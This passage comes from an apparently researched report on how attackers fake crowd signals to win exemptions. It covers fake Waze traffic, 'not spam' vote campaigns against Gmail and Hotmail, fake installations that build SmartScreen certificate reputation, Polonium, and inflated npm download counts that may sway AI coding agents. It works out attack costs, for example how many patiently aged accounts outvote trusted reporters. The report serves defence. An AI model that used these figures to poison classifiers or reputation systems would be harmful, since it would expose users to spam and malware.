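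The researchers ran 1,000 simulated cars on one ordinary server, using 2% of its processor capacity, and an automated script could register 1,000 accounts in a day. When they sent all 1,000 cars along a highway in rural Texas, a jam appeared after five minutes and lasted for the full hour of the test.

Most of these experiments created false warnings, but Waze also allowed false exemptions. Drivers could report that an accident or hazard was "not there", and two such reports in a row deleted the warning. The researchers used invented events, but if Waze treated real hazards the same way, two fake accounts could have removed a real warning for everyone. The weighting of speeds should also work in reverse, so a majority of fast simulated cars could hide a real jam.

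### Checking that cars have met

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that relies on the fact that simulated cars cannot come physically near real ones. Waze would occasionally have one phone broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi and a nearby phone report it. If the code matched, Waze would record that the two had met. In highway tests at about 65 mph, phones less than 80 metres apart picked up the signal 98% of the time. Beyond 140 metres, the rate fell below 10%.

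Over time these meetings form a network. Real drivers meet many others, while simulated cars can claim meetings only with each other and with the few real phones that the attacker carries. Waze would start from trusted points, such as the Wi-Fi in hotels, and spread trust along the recorded meetings. Little trust would reach the simulated cars, because few links lead to them, so they would rank at the bottom.

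The researchers tested the ranking on a computer-generated network of 10,000 honest users. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen false car would rank below a randomly chosen honest user. A score of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than guessing.

| False cars | Real phones used by the attacker | Chance of ranking a false car lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | More than 0.983 |
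| 1,000 | At least 500 | About 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.90 |

To defeat the defence with 1,000 false cars, an attacker would need to drive around with at least 500 phones, which greatly increases c. However, detection was weakest for the smallest group, and an attacker needs only a small group to meet a threshold of "several cars". The operator also has to decide how many low-ranked users to exclude. If it excluded the bottom 10% of the 11,000 participants, it would lose at least 100 honest drivers even if it caught all 1,000 false ones.

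All these ranking results come from simulation. Wang and colleagues had no suitable data on how real drivers meet, and did not claim that Waze would get the same figures. They did test the Wi-Fi exchange with real phones and cars.

### 99 phones in a handcart

Checking that a phone is physically present does not show that it is in a car. In February 2020, the German artist Simon Weckert became widely known for pulling 99 smartphones through Berlin in a red handcart. Google Maps registered the phones as slow traffic and showed a jam. The Japan Media Arts Festival's award page for the work, *Google Maps Hacks*, describes green streets turning red and the app rerouting drivers.

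Each phone had its own Google account and SIM card. Weckert could not afford to buy that many, even second-hand, so he borrowed some from friends for a day and rented the rest. Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) reports that this took more than a year to organise, but that someone else later produced a jam with about 20 phones. The evidence for the original jam is Weckert's video and his account, with no independent measurements. Google replied with a joke about cars, carts and camels and did not dispute the result.

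Weckert got the idea at a May Day demonstration, where marchers carrying phones had unintentionally made Google Maps show a huge traffic jam, although there was hardly a car nearby. A co-location check would probably have accepted the marchers' phones and the ones in the handcart, because they were all physically present and close to other people's phones.

### Why Tesla's list is a different target

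Because Tesla collected data from cars it had built and sold, it was much better placed to reject reports from nonexistent devices than Waze and Google Maps, which accept data from any phone with the app. However, Tesla's announcement described no such check. Simulating 1,000 phones is weak evidence of how hard it would be to simulate five Teslas. An attacker might instead tamper with real Teslas. Keen Security Lab showed that outsiders could get into Autopilot's computer, but did not report using that access to send false observations to the fleet.

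Drivers would also notice a false jam when they reached the empty road, but a false entry on Tesla's list would have no visible effect until a car needed to brake.

Finally, traffic data expires quickly. A false jam in Waze disappeared after about half an hour unless more slow cars came through, so an attacker had to keep supplying them. Tesla announced no expiry for entries on its list, so an attacker who managed to falsify a few passes might have had to do it only once.

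## Votes of "not spam" in Gmail and other mail services

Anyone with a free email account can vote on whether a message is spam, and unlike Tesla's drivers, they risk nothing by voting wrongly. Spammers have cast false votes in bulk. A Google researcher counted at least four large campaigns against Gmail in the winter of 2017–18, and Microsoft described an earlier one against its Hotmail service in a 2010 lawsuit.

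### How clicks become a sender's reputation

Gmail users can report spam that reached their inbox, or click "not spam" on a legitimate message in the spam folder. Google (2007) told users that each click adjusts their personal filter, which can override the general filter. Google also combines the click with other people's reports on the same message or sender, so each click affects users who never voted.

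Taylor (2006), in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, described how Google used these clicks to calculate a score for each sender, called a reputation. Because anyone can forge a sender's address, Gmail first had to establish who had really sent a message. It used two authentication standards, SPF and DomainKeys, which let a domain's owner vouch for mail sent from that domain. According to Metro (2007), who summarised the paper in *Gmail's spam filtering*, Gmail could authenticate 74% of legitimate mail and about 40% of spam this way.

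A sender's reputation was a percentage, from 0% for one who sent only spam to 100% for one who sent no spam. It depended on users' votes and on how Gmail had classified the sender's earlier messages. In Metro's example, mail from senders below 5% goes straight to the spam folder and mail from those above 80% straight to the inbox. A statistical filter examines only the rest.

A reputation above the upper limit is a broad learned exemption because it covers whatever the sender writes next. Suppose Gmail has counted 1,000 messages from a sender, 700 of them as legitimate. At 70%, the filter still examines the sender's mail. If each false vote simply moved one message from the spam count to the legitimate count, 101 of them would raise the reputation to 80.1%, and the filter would stop examining the mail. The number of votes needed grows with the sender's volume, so a sender with the same reputation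 and a million messages on record would need about 100,000.

*The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, reports that by 2007 Google was also keeping reputations for network addresses, and that some scores could change very quickly. It also reports that many users seldom or never reported spam, and many hardly ever looked in the spam folder. If nobody reports a message or moves it out of the spam folder, the filter appears to have classified it correctly. If fewer than half the recipients reported a new kind of spam, a careless choice of training data could teach the filter that most of it was legitimate. Google used several rules of thumb to avoid this, but did not list them.

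Users vote "not spam" far less often than they report spam. Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, studied a sample of reports from a large mail provider in which users reported about 1.5 million messages a day as spam and only 30,000 as not spam. An attacker who wants something exempted therefore competes with far fewer honest votes than one who wants something blocked.

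### The campaigns against Hotmail and Gmail

In June 2010 Microsoft sued a Connecticut man and several companies over what it believed was one of the largest spam attacks ever on Hotmail. Microsoft alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). The accounts allegedly moved up to 200,000 messages a day from junk folders to inboxes, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*. That figure is more than six times the daily number of "not spam" votes in the sample that Zheleva and colleagues studied, though the two services may have differed in size.

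According to the complaint, the votes also led to an exemption. An associate of the accused allegedly told Microsoft that the messages were not spam and cited statistics on how many users had marked them as "not spam", which persuaded Microsoft to unblock the mail. These are one side's allegations, and the main defendant did not respond to MediaPost. If they are accurate, the human check failed because the reviewer relied on numbers that the attacker had falsified. F5's advice to consider suggestions that come from many different addresses could lead to the same mistake.

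Hired voters also defeat any test that distinguishes people from programs. Taylor and colleagues had already found spammers creating thousands of Gmail accounts, although each registration required solving a puzzle that only a human was supposed to be able to solve. The spammers had people solve the puzzles for them, some for pay and some without knowing whom they were helping.

An attacker can steal accounts instead of creating them. In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues examined four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found spammers using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which kept the senders' addresses in use for longer. Their detection method, which groups accounts by similar behaviour, identified 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised and wrongly flagged 0.17% of honest ones. At that rate, a provider with 100 million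 honest users would wrongly flag 170,000 of them, but few would notice if it only stopped counting their votes.

Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, described the Gmail campaigns in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). He wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. A chart of this activity showed at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein called the technique "model skewing" because the false votes enter the training data and shift the boundary the classifier learns between spam and legitimate mail.

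This account comes from the company under attack. The four attempts show that spammers considered the method worth repeating, but Bursztein did not say whether any of them got more spam delivered.

### Limits on training data and checks before release

One of the three countermeasures Bursztein recommended is to prevent a small group of users or network addresses from supplying a large part of the training data, either by limiting how many examples each may contribute or by giving less weight to each further report from the same source. With a limit of 10 votes per account, someone who wants 200,000 votes needs 20,000 accounts, which are somewhat harder to get than clicks. The limit would have done little against an attacker with millions of accounts, the number Microsoft alleged in the Hotmail case.

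Another defence is to compare each newly trained classifier with its predecessor before relying on it, for instance by running both on the same mail but acting only on the old one's verdicts. A large unexplained change is a warning. However, a campaign that exempted 50,000 messages out of a billion would change only 0.005% of the verdicts. An attacker could also spread the change over many releases, as in the "boiling frog" attack on network traffic.

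The remaining measure is a "golden dataset", a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages that a new classifier must judge correctly before release. Of the three measures, it protects best against poisoning that lets old spam through again, because the attacker's votes cannot alter the collection. It covers a new kind of spam only after someone adds examples.

The provider applies all three to the pool of votes or to the finished classifier, without needing to know which voters are honest.

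### Giving accurate reporters more weight

Other filters try to take into account how reliable each user is. Vipul's Razor, an open-source spam filter from 1998, let its users report spam to one another, and its creator later co-founded Cloudmark to develop the idea. In a white paper, Cloudmark says that its service protects some 180 million people and that it aims to decide whether a message is spam from the first few reports. Relying on so few reports is safe only if the reporters are reliable, so Cloudmark's system evaluates each reporter's record.

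Cloudmark had left many details of its algorithms unpublished when Zheleva and colleagues designed a similar system and set out every step:

1. A user nominates a message by reporting it as spam. The software reduces the message to a fingerprint, which stays the same if the spammer changes a few words, so that reports on near-identical messages count together.
2. The software adds the reporter's trust, a number between 0 and 1, to the fingerprint's score. It ignores reporters whose trust is below a minimum.
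3. When enough trusted users agree, the score passes a threshold and the system treats every message with that fingerprint as spam.
4. The system then raises the trust of some of the users who reported the message first.
5. If anyone votes "not spam" on a message that the trusted users have identified as spam, the system lowers that person's trust.

The new weights follow two formulas:

after a reward: new trust = old trust + α × (1 − old trust)

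after a penalty: new trust = old trust − β × old trust

Both α and β lie between 0 and 1. With a low α and a high β, reporters gain trust slowly and lose it quickly. If α is 0.1, a new account's trust rises from 0 to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.27 after its first three rewards. If β is 0.9, a single penalty cuts a reporter's trust from 0.9 to 0.09. The system grants at most one reward per period, such as a day, but imposes a penalty for every wrong "not spam" vote.

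In a hypothetical vote with these weights, twenty proven reporters, each with a trust of 0.9, report a message as spam. The spammer has 150 accounts that have each earned one reward, and they all vote "not spam".

| | Votes | Trust per voter | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spam" | 20 | 0.9 | 18 |
| "Not spam" | 150 | 0.1 | 15 |

The spammer's 150 votes outnumber the 20 opposing votes but lose by 15 to 18 when weighted by trust. The penalty then cuts the trust of each of the 150 accounts to 0.01. Accounts that have earned no rewards have a trust of 0, so even a million of them would make no difference.

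### What the trusted reporters caught

Zheleva and colleagues tested their system on 30 days of reports about messages that the provider's existing filter had missed. Experts at the provider had labelled about 800 fingerprints a day as clear spam. The researchers chose their first trusted users from people who had reported spam promptly and had never confused it with legitimate mail. The system then added or removed users over 20 simulated days. One group grew from 2,089 to 2,558 users.

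Groups chosen on a single day were too small to be much use, and reported only 5% to 14% of the spam fingerprints in the following days. When the researchers combined the groups from 20 days, they had 34,803 trusted users, fewer than 1% of the provider's accounts. On an average day, these users together reported 43.8% of the fingerprints. Most of this coverage came from the initial choice of users, since the same groups covered 40.8% before the system added anyone.

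The trusted users also reported faster. They sent 92% of their reports within a day of receiving the message, compared with 83.5% for everyone else. Their average report came at least a day earlier than other users' for 35.6% of the fingerprints, and later for 6%.

The 43.8% is a best case, in which one trusted report is enough to classify a message as spam. Coverage fell significantly when the system required more than one. In their main tests, the researchers set the threshold at 0.2% of the trusted group, or about 70 fully trusted users out of 34,803. They could not measure how much legitimate mail the system would have blocked, because the data had no reliable labels for it.

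### Malicious reporters in a simulation

Few users in the real data lost any trust, which the researchers attributed to nobody trying to cheat. They therefore simulated 1,000 users, 15% of them malicious. The malicious users were much more active than the others and made up half of each day's reporters. They correctly identified spam in 30% of their reports, to build up trust, and falsely voted "not spam" in the other 70%. A user needed a score of 0.9 to count as trusted.

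| α (gain) | β (loss) | Malicious share of the trusted group | Honest users who became trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 8% | 96% |

With the most forgiving settings (α = 0.5, β = 0.1), malicious users made up almost the same share of the trusted group as of the population, so the reputation system filtered out hardly anyone. The strictest settings kept all malicious users out of the trusted group, but also excluded more than a fifth of the honest users for their mistakes.

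These attackers were not very clever, though, because they lied in most of their votes while trying to earn trust with the same accounts. When the researchers let the malicious users report correctly every time, the strict settings no longer kept them out, but their share of the trusted group stayed below 20% when they held 15% of all accounts. Zheleva and colleagues concluded that the damage stays within reasonable limits unless malicious users own most of a provider's accounts.

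That conclusion depends on how their design treats "not spam" votes. Such a vote can reduce trust in the voter, but it cannot exempt a message, however trusted the voter is. At worst, infiltrators can stop reporting spam, which makes the system less useful but leaves the provider's older filter unchanged. The design defends against poisoned exemptions by not learning any exemptions, so it doesn't help a legitimate sender whom the filter blocks by mistake. The researchers considered a system that recognises honest "not spam" votes desirable but harder to build, because such votes are so rare. They suggested that users could earn the necessary trust by reporting spam correctly.

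### Accounts that vote honestly first

A provider that took up this suggestion would be vulnerable to patient attackers, who could have an account report spam accurately for a few weeks and then use the trust it had earned to cast one false "not spam" vote. Zheleva and colleagues calculated the minimum wait. An account that starts with a trust of 0 and earns a reward every day has a trust of 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ after n days. With α = 0.1, it needs 22 days to reach 0.9. In the main tests on real data, α and the minimum trust were both 0.3, so a new account would reach exactly the minimum after one reward and exceed it after two.

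In the earlier example, the spammer has to outweigh 20 proven reporters with a total weight of 18. The number of accounts this takes falls quickly as the accounts mature:

| Rewarded days per account | Trust per account | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 1 | 0.10 | 181 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 35 |
| 14 | 0.77 | 24 |
| 22 | 0.90 | 20 |

After three weeks, the attacker needs no more accounts than there are honest reporters, and twenty is a realistic number of honest reporters. The 800 clear spam fingerprints in the provider's data drew about 15,000 reports a day from all users, or roughly 19 per fingerprint. Only some of those users would have been trusted.

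In the cost model, the waiting raises c, the cost of one identity, because each account has to be kept active and has to vote well. But c may still be low, since a program can do the voting and a hijacked account may already have a good record from its owner's honest votes. An attacker with 20 accounts would have to earn up to 440 rewards in 22 days. Earning them by reporting other people's spam would help the provider, but Zheleva and colleagues warned that a spammer could send a batch of spam, report it first and collect the reward. They recommended rewarding a random selection of the early reporters, which slows this down.

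The harshest penalty for betrayal in the simulation also sets an attacker back only about as much as abandoning the account and opening another. An account that falls from 0.9 to 0.09 needs 21 rewarded days to recover, while a new account needs 22. Friedman and Resnick described this problem with cheap pseudonyms.

More seriously, the system imposes the penalty only if it has classified the message as spam, so the attacker's accounts keep their trust if the false votes win. A provider might also penalise the losing side of each vote to discourage false reports of spam. But if the false votes won, the 20 honest reporters would drop to 0.09 each, or 1.8 in total, and two of the attacker's accounts could outvote them the next time. Agreement with other trusted users measures accuracy only while honest users hold most of the voting weight. When they don't, a provider needs evidence from outside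 the vote, such as experts' labels or complaints from victims, to find out who was right.

### What mail providers disclose

It is unclear how much weight Gmail gave a "not spam" vote in 2025 or 2026, or whether that weight depended on the voter's record. In *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, written for companies that send bulk mail, Kumaran (2022) called user feedback "key" to the filtering. Kumaran said the filters learn when users mark mail as spam or signal that they want a sender's messages, but gave no weights or thresholds.

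Google's help page *Gmail marks valid email messages as spam* describes a narrower effect, in which marking a message as not spam teaches Gmail how to handle messages "addressed to you". False votes would help an attacker only if they also affected other users' mail. The help page does not rule this out, and the statements from 2007 and 2022 both describe filters that learn from users collectively.

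Providers are more open about spam reports than about "not spam" votes. Google shows bulk senders what percentage of their messages recipients mark as spam. Mail providers have announced that this rate must stay below 0.3%, and planned to enforce the limit from February 2024 but later postponed enforcement, according to Word to the Wise's *Gmail says your unsubscribe "Needs work"*. If a provider counted all recipients alike, an attacker could lower the rate without casting any votes, by also sending mail to accounts that never complain. For example, if 1,000 of 100,000 recipients complain, the rate is 1%, and sending mail to another 234,000 such accounts would bring it just under the limit.

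Google has a good reason to keep the details secret. Taylor and colleagues mentioned that sorting each user's spam folder by how suspicious the messages looked would help people find legitimate mail. Spammers, who regularly send test messages to their own accounts, could also have used the order to see how close they were to getting through. This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to measure how many false votes are needed to get an exemption. Wang and colleagues made that kind of measurement for traffic jams in Waze.

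## Windows SmartScreen and Smart App Control, which trust familiar files

Microsoft also learns exceptions from Windows users, but it counts installations instead of clicks. If many people have installed a program and Microsoft has found no sign of malicious behaviour, Windows stops warning people about it. Two monitors work this way. SmartScreen has warned people about unfamiliar downloads since Windows 8, and Smart App Control, a stricter monitor for Windows 11, blocks unfamiliar code.

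### How Windows looks up a file

Browsers mark each program they download as coming from the internet. When the user opens the program, SmartScreen sends details of it to a Microsoft cloud service, including the file's hash and the publisher's certificate, if the file has one. A hash is a fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. A certificate is a digital credential that a publisher uses to sign files, so that Windows can tell where they came from and whether anyone has altered them.

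Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's security software Defender, explains the lookup in *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep*, an article on the blog text/plain that he last updated in September 2026. The service draws on records of many billions of files, which show when Defender first encountered each file, how common it is and whether there is any evidence against it. Windows runs a "known good" file without a warning, blocks a "known bad" one and shows a prompt for an "unknown" one, which the user can still choose to run. Only the "known good" verdict amounts to a learned exemption. Windows also shows a prompt when it cannot reach the service, so a lost connection does not exempt a file.

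### Installations as votes

A file's prevalence is the number of machines or users already seen with it. Microsoft's current guidance for developers, *SmartScreen reputation*, gives no exact threshold but estimates that a new file may need several weeks and "hundreds of clean installs from a wide audience" before the warning disappears.

Each of those installations is an implicit signal. Requiring them to be clean adds some evidence about the outcome, as Tesla's requirement of a safe pass did, but a program that secretly copies files may look clean for months.

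Prevalence is useful because malware is usually rare. *Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011), a paper on a similar system at the security company Symantec, explains that attackers often alter their malware for each victim or small group of victims to get past virus scanners. Each altered copy has a new hash and no history. An attacker who keeps using the same file can build up prevalence, but also gives antivirus companies more copies and more time to find it.

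Honest publishers sometimes have the same problem. Lawrence describes a Microsoft employee who downloaded Adobe's Acrobat installer and saw a warning that it was uncommon and came from an unknown publisher. Adobe had inserted different data into each download, and the employee's computer had a strict setting that treats such files as unsigned. SmartScreen could therefore identify the installer only by its hash. Because the hash was different for every customer, a million installations would have counted as one vote each for a million different files.

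Companies can also apply stricter rules that use prevalence. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference* describes an optional rule that blocks programs unless they meet "a prevalence, age, or trusted list criterion". Another rule, against ransomware, exempts any file that is "prevalent enough to not be considered as ransomware". A common enough file needs no signature or clean verdict under that rule, so inflated prevalence would be enough to get past it, though Defender's other checks would still apply.

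### How a certificate earns reputation

SmartScreen keeps a reputation for each certificate as well as each file hash, so that developers don't start from zero with every update. The certificate's reputation carries over to new files that the publisher signs with it. Lawrence advises companies to sign everything with a single certificate and keep it for as long as possible, because a replacement may have to build its reputation from scratch.

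Like a sender's reputation in Gmail, a signing certificate's reputation is a broad exemption that covers files nobody has seen yet. It also lowers the cost of an attack. If an attacker fakes 500 clean installations at $2 each and then signs 50 malicious files before Microsoft notices, the campaign costs $1,000, or $20 per exemption. An attacker who steals an established certificate doesn't have to fake any installations.

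Microsoft can withdraw this trust. If a publisher's software breaks Microsoft's rules, the certificate loses its reputation, which also affects the publisher's harmless files. This gives honest publishers a strong reason to guard their certificates, but Microsoft can act only after someone has noticed the malicious file.

Publishers could once skip the waiting period by buying an extended-validation (EV) certificate, which requires more thorough proof of identity. Microsoft announced this option in August 2012. Haber (2012), in *Microsoft SmartScreen & Extended Validation (EV) Code Signing Certificates*, warned that even an EV certificate would lose its reputation if its owner distributed malicious code. According to text/plain, SmartScreen trusted all files with an EV signature by default from about 2013 to about 2019. Since then, a publisher with an EV certificate has had to build a reputation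 for it as for any other certificate, and Microsoft now tells developers that paying extra for one just to avoid warnings is "no longer justified".

Neither Lawrence nor Microsoft's current guidance gives a reason for the change. One likely reason is that proof of a company's identity is little evidence of how its software will behave. Automatic trust also set the distinct-source threshold to zero, so the first malicious file from a new EV certificate could have run without a warning even if nobody had run it before. Now an attacker who passes the identity check still has to build up a history.

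### A campaign of fake installations

Attackers have tried to manufacture such a history. Batchelder and Jia (2013) asked what would happen if the reports reaching an antivirus company were "lying", and Microsoft researchers later found an attack of this kind. *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Parikh, Stewart and Treit, 2018) describes artificial traffic that targeted Windows 8 and was designed to gain reputation quickly for a digital certificate. Class Central's listing of the talk's sections dates the attacks to early 2017.

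The researchers noticed the campaign because Microsoft's models could not classify an unusually large share of the traffic. Overall statistics usually don't reveal poisoning, but these attackers had sent so many reports that they distorted the totals. During the investigation, the team also found low-volume attacks and attacks with unsigned files, which suggests that a more patient attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer.

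According to Parikh and colleagues, the attackers had correctly guessed that the system relied mainly on time, traffic and the certificate. The team responded by adding models that used other features, and together the models removed the fake reports from the training data. It is unclear whether any certificate gained trust before that.

Microsoft also tested how a combination of many models performs when some of them are unreliable. The original combination detected 96.18% of malware and wrongly flagged 0.87% of harmless files. With ten added models that gave random answers, it detected 95.85% and wrongly flagged 0.91%. Random errors are a mild test because they partly cancel out, whereas a poisoned model makes the errors the attacker wants. In a separate test, the combination withstood an attack on one of its models. Neither test covers an attacker who corrupts a source of data that most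 of the models share.

### How Smart App Control differs

SmartScreen checks only the main file of a downloaded program, while Smart App Control checks all the code that Windows loads, including libraries and scripts, wherever it came from. text/plain's *Smart App Control* (2026) explains that Windows looks up unsigned files in a cloud service and loads only those the service identifies as trustworthy. According to Microsoft, a valid signature can take the place of this recognition.

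| | SmartScreen | Smart App Control |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Main file of a downloaded program | All programs, libraries and scripts |
| Unknown file, no signature | Warning, which the user can normally override | Blocked |
| Unknown file, valid signature | Warning that names the publisher | Allowed |
| Known malicious file | Blocked | Blocked |

Smart App Control is stricter than SmartScreen with unsigned files but more lenient with signed ones. It accepts a valid signature in place of a history, while SmartScreen no longer does, even for EV certificates. The Hacker News' *Smart App Control and SmartScreen* (2024) notes that when Smart App Control is on, it also replaces SmartScreen. Turning it on therefore seems to change how much evidence an unsigned file needs to be trusted.

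The security company Elastic examined both monitors in August 2024. Its *Dismantling Smart App Control* reports that Smart App Control rated a test file good about two hours after the researchers ran it on one machine. SmartScreen appeared to require a file to be more widespread globally.

If that single run was what made the file trusted, the distinct-source threshold was one, and an attacker could get an exemption for the price of a computer. But Elastic could not see Microsoft's rules, and the run may only have prompted the cloud service to analyse the file, which it then found harmless. In that case the analysis was the weak point, and requiring more machines would help mainly by giving Microsoft more time and more reports. Dark Reading's *Attackers Use Multiple Techniques to Bypass Reputation-Based Security* repeated the result in Elastic's words, so the result still rests on one company's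 test.

Microsoft does not appear to have announced a higher bar for Smart App Control since then. Its best-documented change, in Windows 11 version 25H2, lets users turn the feature back on after turning it off. Until April 2026 they could not simply do this, so someone who turned it off to run one blocked program could lose the protection for good. *La mise à jour de sécurité KB5127648 peut casser Smart App Control* (Loupia, 2026) reports that a security update greyed out the switch on some PCs. Microsoft acknowledged the bug and suggested two workarounds until it could release a fix.

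### Polonium, which also rated the machines

A count of installations weights every machine equally. Symantec's Polonium also factored in how trustworthy each machine was, much as some mail filters weight spam reports by who submitted them.

Its data came from volunteers who used Symantec's security software and let it report which programs were on their computers. Between 2007 and early 2010, about 48 million machines reported 903 million different files. The researchers turned the reports into a graph, a network with more than 37 billion lines, each joining a file to a machine that had it.

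Polonium used belief propagation, a method in which each point in a network repeatedly adjusts its estimate to take account of its neighbours:

1. Every file starts with an estimated chance of being good. This is 99% for files that experts know to be harmless and 1% for known malware. For all other files, it depends on prevalence.
2. Every machine starts with an estimate based on a secret Symantec formula, which scores how people use the machine and how it behaves.
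3. Each machine slightly raises the estimates of its files if it has a good reputation, and slightly lowers them if it has a bad one.
4. Symantec's formula recalculates the machines' reputations from the new estimates for their files.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the system stops detecting more malware at the permitted rate of false positives.

Suspicion therefore spreads from a known virus to the machines that have it, and from there to other files on those machines. Each link has only a small effect. If g is a machine's chance of being good, the machine multiplies a file's odds of being good by

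r = (0.5 + 0.001 × (2g − 1)) / (0.5 − 0.001 × (2g − 1))

The table shows the result after one round for a file that starts at 50%:

| Machines with the file | All have g = 90% | All have g = 50% | All have g = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 50% | 49.2% |
| 100 | 57.9% | 50% | 42.1% |
| 1,000 | 96.1% | 50% | 3.9% |

Machines with g = 50% have no influence at this step. If Symantec gave newcomers that neutral score, an attacker would gain nothing here by registering a thousand fake machines, but the machines would still raise the file's prevalence and therefore the estimate from step 1. If the attacker could get those machines to g = 90%, for example by having them report only ordinary software for a while, they would lift the file to 96.1%.

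Chau and colleagues tested Polonium on files that experts had already labelled. Among files on at least four machines, it detected 84.9% of the malware after one round and 87.1% after seven, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files. Each round took about three hours. Symantec began using the system in August 2010, and by the end of September it served 120 million people. On files that users were encountering, Symantec's experts found that it raised the detection rate of the company's existing methods by 10 percentage points.

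A false positive rate of 1% would be far too high for a monitor that blocked files on its own, but Symantec expected its other methods to correct most of these errors. The researchers did not simulate machines that send false reports, so little can be learned about poisoning from their results. The reports were anonymous, which protected the volunteers' privacy but would make it harder to find out who was behind a suspicious group.

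Polonium performed worst on rare files. After one round, it detected 48% of the malware among files found on only two or three machines, which the researchers considered too low to be useful. When so few machines have a file, a small error in one machine's reputation can change the verdict. About 850 million of the 903 million files, or 94%, had appeared on only one machine.

Treating all such files as suspicious would not work either. *Large Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* found that harmless files greatly outnumber malicious ones even among files seen only once. One reason is that many legitimate programs change slightly when someone installs them. The study instead trained a classifier on the files' contents, which detected 92% of the malicious files that remained and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, 800 million harmless files would still produce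 about 11 million false positives.

A later system called Aesop linked files that often appear together on the same machines. *Guilt by Association* reports that Aesop detected 99.61% of malware and wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless files. That false positive rate is a hundredth of Polonium's, though the tests differed. Aesop also depends on machines reporting truthfully which files they have.

### The burden on small developers

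Honest programs with few customers look much like malware made for a few victims. They need people to use them before they are trusted, but the warning discourages people from doing so. An independent developer complained about this in *Reputation with OV certificates and are EV certificates still the better option?*, a question on Microsoft's support forum. The developer had bought an ordinary organisation-validated (OV) certificate and submitted the program to Microsoft twice, but the warning still scared off potential customers, most of whom would not return. The developer estimated that it would take a few hundred or a few thousand downloads for the warning to disappear.

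Suppose a program needs 300 clean installations before the warning stops, and five people a day want it. Without a warning, it would reach 300 in 60 days. If the warning drives away four people in five, it takes 300 days. An unsigned program with monthly updates might never reach 300, because each version starts from zero and would need ten clean installations a day before the next version replaced it.

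In the forum thread *Microsoft SmartScreen and OV Certificates*, one developer still saw the warning more than seven weeks after publishing signed programs, and another waited seven months for it to go away. These are individual complaints, and people whose programs passed quickly had little reason to post. But the delays are consistent with Microsoft's estimate that building reputation takes weeks even when all goes well.

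A lower threshold would help both these developers and attackers. If it were 30 installations, the small program in the example would pass in 30 days instead of 300, but an attacker would need only a tenth as many fake installations. Developers have an obvious reason to push for a lower threshold, while most of the users a higher one would protect don't know the threshold exists. Microsoft first let programs signed with EV certificates skip the wait, then ended that exemption.

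Microsoft now offers developers ways to rely less on the crowd's judgment. It signs programs in the Microsoft Store itself, and SmartScreen never warns about them. It also sells a signing service for about $10 a month, after checking the developer's identity. The service makes it cheaper to carry reputation from one version to the next, but the first version still triggers the warning. Microsoft advises developers to tell early customers to expect the warning and to verify the publisher before going ahead. Someone distributing malware can tell people the same thing, and a customer who has learned to expect the warning is less likely to stop.

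To reduce friction, Microsoft starts Smart App Control in an evaluation mode that tracks how people use the device, and Windows turns it on automatically only where it seems a good fit. Lawrence writes that it works well for most consumers but tends to cause too much friction for developers and companies, who often use unsigned or uncommon code. Leaving it off gives those users fewer false positives, but the machines used to build and sign everyone else's software then often lack this protection.

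## Faked popularity of software packages and AI agent skills

The developers for whom Smart App Control gets in the way too much also install a lot of other people's code. Most programs contain packages, which are ready-made code that developers download from public registries. The main registry for JavaScript, npm, belongs to GitHub, which also hosts the source code of millions of projects in folders called repositories. npm shows how many times each package has been downloaded, and GitHub shows how many users have given a repository a star, which is like a "like" on social media.

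Weekly downloads are usually the first thing a developer checks in an unfamiliar package, according to *Reputation Radar #12* (2026), a newsletter from the security vendor Reput.io. A high number suggests that many people have used the code and that one of them would have noticed anything dangerous. The effect resembles a learned exemption, although no software grants it; the developer just examines a popular package less closely, or not at all.

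AI agents now make some of these choices themselves. An agent such as Claude Code can search for a package, install it and run it. Users also extend their agents with skills they find in public marketplaces. Skills are files of instructions, each for a particular kind of task.

### Scores that include popularity

A few tools formally take popularity into account, such as the optional Windows rule that exempts common files from a ransomware check. Several services also publish health scores for packages that combine popularity with other evidence. DepScope's *compromise*, a page about an ordinary text-processing package of that name, gives up to 20 of 100 points for popularity. The package got none of them but still scored 64 and was rated "safe to use". On Snyk's *compromise*, the same package scores 86 and is listed as an "influential project". The two services evidently measure popularity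 very differently.

Suppose a new malicious package earned full marks for maintenance and security on DepScope's scale, because its owner updated it often and nobody had reported a flaw. If it earned nothing for maturity, community or popularity, it would score 50. If faked downloads could then earn it all the points for popularity, it would score 70 and overtake the honest text-processing tool.

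A score becomes a formal exemption only if a company lets every package above a certain score through without review, and it is unclear how many companies do. Tenable's *Download pumping* reports that developers and security tools frequently use download counts to judge whether a package is legitimate, but a tool can use them as one piece of evidence and still run its other checks. In most of the cases below, people or language models simply trusted what looked popular or established.

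### Downloads without users

In the cost model, an attacker pays k × c for votes from k separate sources. A download count doesn't require separate sources. One computer can download the same package thousands of times, so the cost c of one more vote is close to zero.

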